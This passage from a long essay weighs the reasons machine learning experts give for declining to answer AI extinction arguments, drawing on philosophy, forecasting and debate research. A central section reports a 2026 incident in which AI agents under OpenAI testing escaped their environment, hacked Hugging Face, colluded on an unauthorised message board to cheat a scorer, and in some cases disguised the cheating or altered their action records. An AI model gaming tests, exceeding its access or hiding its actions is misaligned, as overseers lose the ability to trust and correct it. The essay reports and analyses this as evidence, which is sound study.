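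Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. They also agreed on some large questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

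Adversarial collaborations sometimes change participants' beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% of respondents reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't yet possible for questions about what will happen by 2100.

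The sceptics' result is only weak support for our researcher's low estimate, because they were a poor match for her. They spent twice her 40 hours and their median rose by two hundredths of a percentage point, but the organisers had picked them for holding a firm view and defending it well. They had also already been through a tournament on the subject, so they had probably heard any argument that could have won them over quickly. Gates's interviewees were mostly new to the arguments, and 15% of those who answered the follow-up said that a single conversation had led them to do something new in their work. At 15%, studying would be worth 150 hours to our researcher even in the less favourable case. But "something new" might mean reading a couple of papers, which would be worth far less than 1,000 hours. I suspect 2% is too low for someone who has never seen the arguments and too high for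 someone who has already studied them and disagreed.

### Can you ignore an argument because you know it is wrong?

Some people would decline without doing any calculation. If they know that AI will not kill everyone, they know that any argument to the contrary contains a mistake, so reading it seems pointless.

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a paradox in a 1972 lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the version that Gilbert Harman published in 1973, which runs roughly as follows when applied to a claim I know to be false:

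1. I know that the claim is false.
2. So I know that any evidence for it is misleading, because it points to something false.
3. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
4. So I can disregard all future evidence for the claim.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would let people ignore any evidence against something they know. In the encyclopedia's example, a man knows that his car is in the car park. When a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like it being towed away, the man concludes that the report must be misleading. He could dismiss a phone call from the towing company in the same way, and then the sight of the empty parking space.

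Harman replied that new evidence can change what I know. Before my colleague speaks, I may know that my car is in the car park, and so know that any evidence to the contrary would be misleading. Once I hear his report, I no longer know where my car is, so I no longer know that the report is misleading and can't dismiss it on that basis.

Kripke was not satisfied with Harman's reply, which applies to someone who has already received the evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) explains that Kripke's argument was about a resolution made in advance. A quick-thinking dogmatist will make sure never to receive the evidence, by avoiding his colleague and switching off his phone. This is the version that matters for declining to answer, because a researcher who never opens Bostrom's book won't come across the argument that might have unsettled her.

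One answer to Kripke, from the philosopher Bob Beddor, uses Good's theorem. He argues that if it's irrational to throw away evidence that takes no time or effort to get, it's also irrational to plan to do so. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this holds only when the evidence takes little time or effort, and that it can be rational to stop inquiring when it takes a lot. So the dogmatist, like everyone else, has to weigh the value of more evidence against the time and effort of getting it.

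Weak evidence causes a different problem. If I know that a coin is fair, an unusual run of heads doesn't make me stop knowing it, so Harman's reply gives me no reason to take the run into account. Someone who was sure that alignment would be easy could dismiss each small failure of an AI system this way, and never notice that there had been a hundred. But scientists do have to discard some data. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he left out droplets whose readings fell too far from the plausible range, and he won a Nobel Prize for the result. A historian who later read his notebooks was shocked at how much Millikan had omitted.

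The 2016 paper defends the dogmatist up to a point. It distinguishes what someone should do given the facts from what she should do given what she knows. Given the facts, a sick woman should drink from a cup that contains a cure, even if she has no idea that it does. Likewise, if the extinction argument is wrong, a researcher who only wants to avoid false beliefs does well to ignore it. But she can't give this as her reason unless she knows that she knows the argument is wrong, and other people can't tell from her confidence whether she does.

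Few of the sceptics quoted so far claim to know any such thing. Melanie Mitchell said "very unlikely". The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a probability of 0.12%, and one member of that group said a 1% risk would be high. People who give a probability above zero accept that the argument could be right, so they couldn't use Kripke's reasoning even if it were sound.

### Fantl and his critics

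The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that you can know an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling and you can't find the mistake. For example, most people who see a trick proof that 1 equals 2 know it fails even if they can't find the line that divides by zero.

Fantl says that if you know an argument is misleading, you should not engage with it open-mindedly, because that would mean being willing to lose confidence in something you know. You might still engage with a closed mind, hearing the other person out with no intention of changing your view. He thinks this is sometimes wrong too, because it can be manipulative or ineffective. An example would be an expert who has already made up her mind about extinction but pretends to be curious in a public debate.

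McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disagrees with Fantl. She thinks closed-minded engagement can be fruitful without problematic deception, and that its value is clearer when we consider how false and possibly harmful beliefs spread from person to person. This seems right for a written rebuttal. Thorstad's readers can check his reasoning, however likely he is to change his mind. The reply may also help its readers more than the person it answers, as with the 1,000 colleagues who each save an hour.

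Fantl also claims that one way to know an argument is misleading is to lack expertise in the methods it uses. An expert who can't find a mistake has some reason to worry that there isn't one, because she would expect to find it, whereas an amateur would expect to miss it even if it were there. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge while dismissing counterarguments.

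The parts of an extinction argument that concern how AI systems learn fall within a machine learning researcher's own field, so on this claim, her failure to find a mistake there is some evidence that they are sound. She is closer to an amateur on the parts that come from decision theory, but even an amateur needs some independent way of knowing that the conclusion is false. She can use arithmetic to check the conclusion of the trick proof, but for extinction she would have to rely largely on other experts, and they are divided, with Hinton and Bengio among those who take the risk seriously. Fantl may be right that people can ignore arguments they know to be misleading, but very few people know that about extinction arguments.

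### Four tests for a stated reason

When an expert gives a reason for declining, we can ask four things about it.

1. Does it bear on truth? If it does, it's worth asking whether it is right. If it doesn't, as with "I have no time", listeners who already doubt the danger shouldn't become more confident when they hear it.

2. What does it license? A reason might justify silence, a short answer or a confident denial, and these need increasing support. Our speech recognition researcher, after deciding against the 40 hours, can say nothing, or say that she hasn't looked into it and has her doubts. She can't call the argument nonsense, because her calculation was only about her time. Problems arise when someone has a good reason for silence and uses it to support a denial.

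3. Does the speaker apply it to other claims? Margaret Mitchell's rule about strangers' emails passes easily. It would be different if a researcher refused to discuss extinction because nobody can predict the distant future, and then predicted that AI would cure most diseases by 2050. An inconsistency like this doesn't make the reason false, but it does suggest that something else is doing the work.

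4. What evidence would end it? A lack of time ends with a free month or a grant. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said what would move them: one of their strongest test questions was whether, by 2030, an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked them how much their estimates would change if it did. A researcher who can't think of anything that would make the argument worth answering has taken up the resolution that Kripke described, and would need to know that the argument is wrong to justify it.

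## Are the claims too speculative to answer?

When Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", the first part was a judgement about probability. The second part is harder to pin down, because an expert who calls the claim speculative may have any of these complaints in mind:

- nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone;
- no data support the claim;
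- nothing could ever refute it;
- its supporters don't agree on what the argument is;
- the danger is too far in the future to study.

### Andrew Ng asks for a mechanism

Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience. In June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, he responded in his newsletter, The Batch. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He accepted that AI posed other risks, including bias, lost jobs and concentration of power. He said he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, asked readers whom he should talk to, and promised to report back.

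People had told Andrew Ng that AI could cause human extinction, for example if a bad actor used it to make a bioweapon, or if an AI system wiped us out inadvertently, as humans have done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch at Halloween, he called these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and said they came down to "it could happen".

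Ng doesn't mention systems that resist being corrected or switched off, a central step in what Swoboda and colleagues call the more prominent argument. He may not have heard of it, or he may have found it just as vague. Readers can't tell which, because he never names a premise and says why it fails.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company, made a similar complaint three years later. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. But he argues that even if they also wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they could kill everyone, and he has never seen a proponent do this with any sophistication. He thinks the best attempt is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he finds its account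 of the extinction itself weak. He had also reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*, so a defender can look up his objections.

Proponents find it difficult to give a satisfying account of how AI would cause extinction. A general account sounds vague, but each detail they add makes it less likely that events would go exactly that way. Proponents often reply that you can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat you. That expectation is reasonable in chess because champions have beaten beginners many times. There is no such record of very capable machines competing against humanity, so a sceptic can fairly ask what the expectation is based on.

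### No data, and no way to check the forecasters

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a careful version of the complaint about data. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how anyone could justify a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction to somebody who doubts it.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to provide a reference class for it. A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records, as with asteroid strikes, where the physics is well understood, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology will progress or how governments will respond. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament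 that supplied the sceptics for the adversarial collaboration, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The experts' median was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters.

We can usually judge forecasters by how often they have been right, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She says 1% even when the true chance is one in a million, so she can be wrong by a factor of 10,000. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her habit changes only one forecast in a hundred and adds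 an average of about 0.00003 to the penalty for that one. Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she is worse, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common method.

Those numbers assume that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts under either method. At ten forecasts a day, that would still take 27 years.

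Some people who quote high figures may not mean them very precisely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI lab can use a figure like that as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

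However, the five-step extinction argument contains no percentages, so discrediting the forecasts doesn't refute any of its steps. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such forecasts in public policy.

Experts can also engage with the steps of an argument while disliking how abstract they are. In *AI Safety* (November 2024), the blogger levon003, a sceptic who works in a field adjacent to machine learning, described a call with two AI safety researchers. levon003 came away thinking that the arguments rest on logic and philosophy and raise few questions that data could settle, except perhaps in hindsight. But levon003 then read an introduction by the researcher Richard Ngo and disputed particular claims in it. Ngo thinks that machines could far surpass us because they escape many of the limits on human brains. levon003 replied in one paragraph that those limits might not be the ones that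 matter, since it's unclear how much more a person could do by thinking 100 times faster.

### Who has to prove what?

In his Halloween letter, Ng added that he couldn't prove AI won't wipe us out, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and kill us. He is right, but it is possible to write a detailed rebuttal without such proof, as Thorstad did. Ng could answer the alien argument by pointing out that nobody has any evidence of aliens who are close enough to reach us and want to kill us.

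Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, puts the burden of proof on people who make claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned their board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Bender responded in a series of posts that AGI does not exist, and that people who make extraordinary claims about it must supply extraordinary evidence and submit it to peer review. She called the idea that text generators will lead to a machine that turns on humanity "unscientific nonsense", and said that reporters do the public a disservice by presenting the subject as a debate. Unlike Ng, who had asked to hear the argument, she refused to treat it as a serious question.

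Her criticism of the Reuters story was fair. The story relied on unnamed sources describing a system that Reuters could not examine, and the reported breakthrough was only in school-level maths. But Bostrom's argument had been in print for nine years by then, so the story's weaknesses don't count against it.

The burden of proof rule lets Bender withhold belief in an extraordinary claim if nobody supplies evidence for it. It doesn't show that the claim is false. Once somebody has published an argument with numbered premises, she can still say that the evidence for them is poor, but it would help to know which ones she means.

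People also place the burden of proof differently depending on the decision they face. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want governments to restrict AI, because a state should be able to justify limiting people's freedom. For this reason they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why they might underestimate it. But governments usually require companies to show that their medicines and nuclear reactors are safe. Axios notes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Whether we should treat AI like a reactor depends partly on how dangerous it is, so a rule about the burden of proof can't settle the dispute by itself.

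### Several arguments, and uncertain dates

There are several extinction arguments, and answering all of them takes much more work than answering one. But many share a step, such as the claim that alignment is hard, and a good objection to that step would weaken every argument that relies on it.

Sometimes the two sides disagree about so much that a reply is unlikely to persuade anyone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects on society depend more on how people adopt it than on its raw capabilities, and that adoption takes time, as it did with earlier technologies. They say it is hard to find middle ground with supporters of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, because the two groups make different assumptions about cause and effect. Someone who thinks adoption will be slow expects many chances to correct mistakes, but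 that won't reassure a proponent who expects a system to act without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

One complaint is that the risk is too distant to discuss yet. Cointelegraph's *Meta chief AI scientist says AI won't threaten humans* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called talk of existential risk "premature". The best reason for this view is Littman's point about airbags, that you can't design safeguards for a machine nobody understands yet.

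But a reason that depends on the date can stop being valid. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who takes the extinction risk seriously, recalled in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that before deep learning took off in 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. By September 2026 proponents were giving much closer dates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon and the people he describes may well be wrong. Still, an expert who says the danger is too distant to study must now explain why those dates are wrong. Refuting the earliest date is not enough, since Marcus's case against extinction by 2030 does not rule it out by 2050.

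### Is a confident denial any less speculative?

Many of the people who make these complaints seem to think that an abstract argument can't support a strong conclusion without data. This is understandable in machine learning, where ideas often look right on paper and then fail in experiments. Long arguments are also fragile. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is about 35%.

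But if we can't predict the future from abstract arguments, we can't use them to rule out extinction either. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay about risk probabilities, asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and he wondered how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. A possible answer is that we can sometimes compare two risks without knowing the size of either. I don't know my chance of dying in a car crash this year, but I know that a seat belt lowers it. Their claim about restrictions still needs evidence, which they left for a later essay.

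In his June letter, Ng agreed that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, and mentioned old fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that cars would destroy the world. This treats past panics as a reference class for fears about AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nothing in the past resembles AI closely enough to support a forecast of extinction, then lifts and cars can't support a forecast of safety either.

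So an expert who distrusts abstract arguments has a good reason to say "I don't know". She can also reasonably start from a low probability, since most disasters people imagine never happen. But if she says the chance is below one in a million, she is making a precise forecast with no more data than Hubinger has for his 10%.

### Which steps can researchers test?

Some steps in the extinction argument are ordinary research questions, but experts who complain about data treat the whole argument as a single claim about the future.

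| Step | What researchers can test now | What they can't test yet |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise instructions have perverse results | whether current systems follow a task's wording but defeat its purpose | whether much more capable systems will still do this |
| Systems seek resources and other useful means | whether agents acquire access that nobody gave them | whether they would do so on a scale that threatens humanity |
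| Capability rises fast | how much AI speeds up AI research | how long the speed-up can feed on itself |
| Systems resist correction | whether current models avoid shutdown or hide what they did | whether future systems will resist despite training against it |
| People permanently lose control | whether today's monitoring and containment work | whether a far more capable system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it |

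The complaint that there are no data applies only to the right-hand column. An expert may still lack the time to answer the questions in the middle column, but she can't dismiss them as untestable.

Answers to those questions could change a sceptic's mind even though they can't settle the conclusion. Suppose she gives each of the first four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and gives the last step 10%. The whole argument then has a probability of about 0.6%. If research convinced her of the first four steps, that would rise to 10%, even if she learned nothing new about the last. If research convinced her instead that systems would not resist correction, the probability of this version of the argument would fall to almost zero.

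In practice, tests on today's systems would not change her mind much, because she could object that they provide little evidence about much more capable ones. That objection is fair, but it also limits how reassured anyone can be when today's systems behave well.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test. It called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

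In August OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident, which *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) described as the big news of the week. OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

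According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigators' findings, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer. Some tried to make their cheating look legitimate or to alter the records of their actions. The investigators saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. They add that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

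The investigation relied on only about 1,300 transcripts, supplied by OpenAI and nearly all from a single week, and it did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its usage credits, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR now wants companies to log such cases and investigate what motivated the agents.

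The incident is evidence for parts of the extinction argument. The agents pursued a good score in ways that defeated the purpose of the test, as the first step predicts. They also obtained access that nobody had given them, as in the second step. The evidence on self-preservation is mixed, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. A defender of the argument can reply that an agent is only supposed to stay in operation as a means to its goal, so it should stop running when that serves the goal better.

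None of this shows that AI is likely to kill everyone. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the investigators did not report any trying to harm people or seize power. Hugging Face detected the break-in. The incident also couldn't show whether a far more capable system would defeat a determined effort to stop it. If the sceptic in the example raised her probability for the first step from 50% to 90%, her probability for the whole argument would rise only from 0.6% to 1.1%.

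So the complaint about missing data has aged badly for the early steps and hardly at all for the last one.

### How sceptics responded

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Marcus called it a wake-up call in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He wanted the industry to slow down or pause, and thought this would happen only if companies were liable for the harm they caused. He took some comfort that the system had not developed a goal of its own, but the extinction argument doesn't require this, since the danger can start with an ordinary goal that people set. Marcus's September article still rejected extinction by 2030. This is consistent with his July reaction, because someone can become more worried about hacking and still see no way it would lead to everyone's death.

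The computer scientist and author Cal Newport, who is not a machine learning specialist, was less troubled. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, he argued that it was no surprise the AI systems hacked, because the test was designed to make them do so, and he blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. He thought it made no sense to say that a language model could develop malicious intent. One of his readers replied that a competent system pursuing a narrow goal can be extremely dangerous without any malice. Newport described a control program carrying out a model's odd plan. He was writing before the August reports came out, and didn't yet know that hundreds of agents had worked together or that some had tried to hide their cheating.

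LeCun had no such excuse when he spoke to *Fortune* for an article published on 1 October. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed test environments, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The investigators found that agents disguised their cheating because they expected the scorer to fail them if it was obvious. The agents were doing what they had been asked only if the request was to get a good score by any means. A gap between what people ask for and what they mean is the first step of the extinction argument. Better containment would probably have stopped these agents, but the claim that it will stop more capable ones is a forecast, and LeCun gives no evidence for it in the article.

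Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considers the incident "a major warning shot" and that it might be the last one we get. She and LeCun are reacting to the same events, which can't settle their disagreement about what more capable systems will do.

Some dismissals were much weaker than the experts' replies. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected replies from users of the social network Bluesky. One user called the attack a marketing pitch, and another said the model had learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answered that if models act out the fiction they are trained on, we should be more worried.

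### What "too speculative" justifies

The complaints fare differently on the four tests. Those about mechanism and data bear on whether a claim is true, because a claim that lacks both is less likely to be correct. The lack of an agreed version of the argument mainly makes replying more work, and the impossibility of proving a negative matters only to someone who thinks a reply must be a proof. Distance in time counts against an argument that gives a date, but otherwise it is a reason to wait.

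Any of the complaints could justify silence, or a short statement that nobody has made the case. Ng's June letter claims little more than that. "Unscientific nonsense" and "zero concerns" are stronger claims, and an expert would need a reason to think that at least one step in the argument is false to support them.

Not everyone applies the standard to their own forecasts. Ng called extinction arguments vague, but in the same letter he wrote that ill-advised regulation is one of the few things that can stop AI from helping people live longer and healthier lives. That is also a broad claim about what an unprecedented technology will do. Narayanan and Kapoor are more consistent. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a track record, and reject forecasts of unique events. However, their claim that restrictions increase the risk is hard to reconcile with this.

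Most of these experts have indicated what would change their minds. Marcus wants a convincing account of how machines would kill everyone, and Bender wants peer-reviewed evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts of extinction could one day have a sound basis, though they don't expect it. LeCun's position is harder to test, because after any escape he can say the containment was badly designed. If he said in advance which designs he considers sound, an escape from one of them would count against his position.

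## Does answering the arguments give them credibility?

An expert who finds the extinction arguments weak could publish a few pages explaining why. One reason to hold back is that the reply might help the arguments. Thomas Dietterich gave a version of this reason for skipping AI Impacts' survey, when he objected that asking about extinction in that way promotes the idea. The reasoning usually runs:

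1. Experts can answer only a few of the claims that people put to them, so when an expert does answer one, onlookers assume that it deserved an answer.
2. Many more people hear about the reply than read it.
3. So the claim gains standing with the public, even if the reply is good.

This is a reason about cost, and people who give it have usually decided on other grounds that the argument is wrong.

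### Levy on platforms

In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy grounds this reasoning in a distinction between evidence about a claim and higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how people came to believe it. If you and a friend split a restaurant bill, and you calculate £34 each and she calculates £36, her answer is higher-order evidence that you may have made a mistake. If she has a doctorate in maths and the sum is hard, you should probably defer to her.

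Levy thinks an invitation to speak at a university works in a similar way. It is evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere, because someone has chosen her from among others as worth hearing. Speaking from a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner provides no such evidence, because speakers there choose themselves.

A good reply doesn't cancel this evidence. If a university invites a climate sceptic to speak, another speaker can refute her claims about the climate, but the invitation is still evidence that she is an expert. Learning how she got the invitation can undo this effect, for instance if she had made a large donation to the university. The peer-reviewed version, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (Levy, 2019), concludes that we may reasonably avoid creating higher-order evidence that would mislead people.

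The evidence misleads only if the speaker is wrong, so only people with good reason to think she is wrong can use Levy's argument. His examples, climate denial and creationism, concern questions that are settled in the sense *Not up for debate* describes, because only one side has empirical evidence and cogent arguments. The question of AI extinction is not settled in that sense.

Levy is also discussing invitations rather than rebuttals. But an expert who publishes a reply has still picked one argument out of many, so some of the same effect seems likely. How much it matters depends on what onlookers already think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an onlooker thinks there is a 5% chance that some argument is serious. She also thinks that serious arguments are right 20% of the time and crank arguments never are, so she gives this one a 1% chance of being right. Then she hears that a well-known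 expert has replied to it. If experts reply to 30% of serious arguments and 3% of crank ones, she should now think there is a 34% chance that the argument is serious and a 7% chance that it is right. If she then reads the reply and it is good enough to cut the 20% to 2%, she ends at 0.7%, slightly below where she started. If most people hear about the reply but never read it, the expert might do better to keep quiet.

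A second onlooker already thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument is serious, because famous scientists support it. She starts out 18% confident that it is correct. Hearing that the expert has replied raises her confidence only to 20%, while reading the reply lowers it to 2%. In her case, the expert has little to lose by replying and a lot to gain.

### Debating creationists

Biologists have faced this choice for decades. *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) explains why Eugenie Scott, who led the National Center for Science Education, turned down every invitation to a formal debate with a creationist. The center defends the teaching of evolution in American schools. Most of her objections were to the events themselves. Religious groups usually sponsored them and filled the hall with supporters. The creationist might speak for 45 minutes or more, making brief false claims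 that each took much longer to correct. She compared the scientist to the Harlem Globetrotters' opponents, whose good shots nobody notices.

Other people at the same organisation later put more weight on credibility. In February 2014, Bill Nye, a popular science broadcaster, debated the creationist Ken Ham on a live stream. Reid and Branch responded in *Confronting Creationism* by urging scientists to decline such challenges, partly because debates "confer unearned legitimacy on the creationist position". In a discussion under his essay, Levy adds that creationists have sought out famous scientists just so they could say they had debated them.

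Not everyone agreed. According to an article in Skeptic, the magazine of the Skeptics Society, scientists have a duty to defend science when it is attacked, and the open question is how best to do it.

Scott refused much less than people sometimes remember. She often appeared with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and ask what their model predicted. She would also have accepted a formal debate on a few agreed topics, with ten minutes for one side, five for a rebuttal and two for a last word. She said the Institute for Creation Research turned this format down whenever anyone offered it. She could also tell people to look up the case for evolution in any library. Biologists who refused to debate had colleagues who had already answered the creationists in print, at great length.

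Machine learning experts can't say the same, because there are few published rebuttals of extinction arguments and philosophers wrote most of them. The experts also disagree among themselves far more than biologists do. Morin's *To debate or not debate* cites a finding that 98% of scientists accept that humans evolved, while Gates's interviewees were split over the alignment argument.

Refusing to answer also sends a signal. One of Levy's readers pointed out that a speaker turned away by a university can pose as a truth-teller the establishment fears. Levy agreed that this risk is real, but thought that whether it outweighs the risk of lending credibility is partly an empirical question and might vary by issue. Scott wasn't worried about creationists calling scientists cowards, because she thought only their own supporters would listen, but proponents of extinction arguments could make the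 same accusation to senators.

### Does replying backfire?

In 2019, the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments with 1,773 people that tested replies to science deniers. Participants heard or read an interview with someone who argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. Schmid and Betsch then randomly assigned them to get either no reply or a reply from an advocate for science, who gave the facts, exposed the denier's rhetorical technique, or did both. For example, if the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe, the advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that no medical product can meet that standard.

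Schmid and Betsch found that, across all conditions, participants' attitudes to the recommended behaviour fell by 0.32 standard deviations and their intention to follow it fell by 0.21. Both fell most when nobody replied, and participants who got a reply did better by 0.49 on attitudes and 0.57 on intentions. A gap of 0.49 means that the average person who got a reply did better than about 69% of those who got none. Giving the facts and exposing the technique each helped, with effects between 0.21 and 0.33, but combining them had no clear added benefit.

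Schmid and Betsch found no sign that replying backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. But replies usually reduced the damage without removing it. In five of the six experiments, audiences were generally less willing to follow the scientific advice afterwards, even when an advocate had answered. So although the two psychologists advise advocates to turn up, they recommend refusing if that would get the whole event cancelled.

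These results carry over to extinction arguments in one important respect, because the public now meets those arguments whether or not machine learning experts reply, just as every participant met the denier's claims whether or not anyone replied. In other respects they carry over poorly. The advocate for vaccines could cite a large body of settled findings, and an expert who doubts extinction has nothing comparable. Schmid and Betsch measured the effects immediately after the discussion, so the effects may fade. They also didn't test people who hear that an expert has replied but never read the reply, and the concern that replying gives the arguments credibility is mainly about those people.

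Morin had students read part of a debate between a scientist and a sceptic about climate change, evolution or genetically modified food, and analysed the answers of the 208 who passed his checks. He found that the debates could influence readers, but that the effects depended on the issue. The figures for vaccines may therefore not hold for AI.

### The Munk Debate

One debate about extinction, held in Toronto on 22 June 2023, did include audience votes. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. LeCun took part even though he considered such a threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) had reported a week earlier in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.

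Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that the sceptics won by three points. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and one of his readers, 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 64% afterwards. Beforehand, 92% had said that they might change their minds. Von Wendt favoured Bengio and Tegmark and had expected them to win easily.

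The result is less reliable than it looks. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people answered. Suppose 1,000 people attended and none changed their mind. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents answered the email, the second vote would still come out at 64% to 36%. A small net change can also occur when many people switch sides in both directions. Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but 13% could have moved one way and 10% the other.

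The debate may not have changed the audience's views at all, and there is no sign that sharing a stage with LeCun and Mitchell won the other side supporters in the hall. However, most of the audience already agreed with the motion before the debate. If the event made the arguments look more respectable, it would have done so mainly for people who read about it in the news, and nobody polled them.

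### The proponents' standing in 2026

Bengio was already respected when he took part in the Munk Debate. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, as Munk Debates told ticket buyers in *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two of the three winners now take the extinction risk seriously.

The proponents' platforms have grown since then. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. Most people who follow the subject probably now resemble the second onlooker in the example above. A critical paper by a professor of speech recognition is unlikely to make any of these people look more important.

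Diplomats listen to Altman and Amodei largely because they run powerful companies, and by Levy's own rule this makes the invitation weaker evidence that they are right. Hinton and Bengio, by contrast, have standing because of their expertise in machine learning, so their worry is the sort of higher-order evidence that Levy thinks outsiders should take into account. A doubter can reply that they are experts in building neural networks, not in forecasting what far more capable systems will do. But she would then be explaining why their endorsement misleads people, which is already part of a public answer.

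Experts still have reason to worry about giving credibility to obscure proponents. If an anonymous blogger predicts that AI will soon kill everyone, a reply from LeCun could bring the blogger thousands of readers. An expert can avoid this by answering Bostrom or Carlsmith instead, since both already have many readers.

### Bender and Hanna

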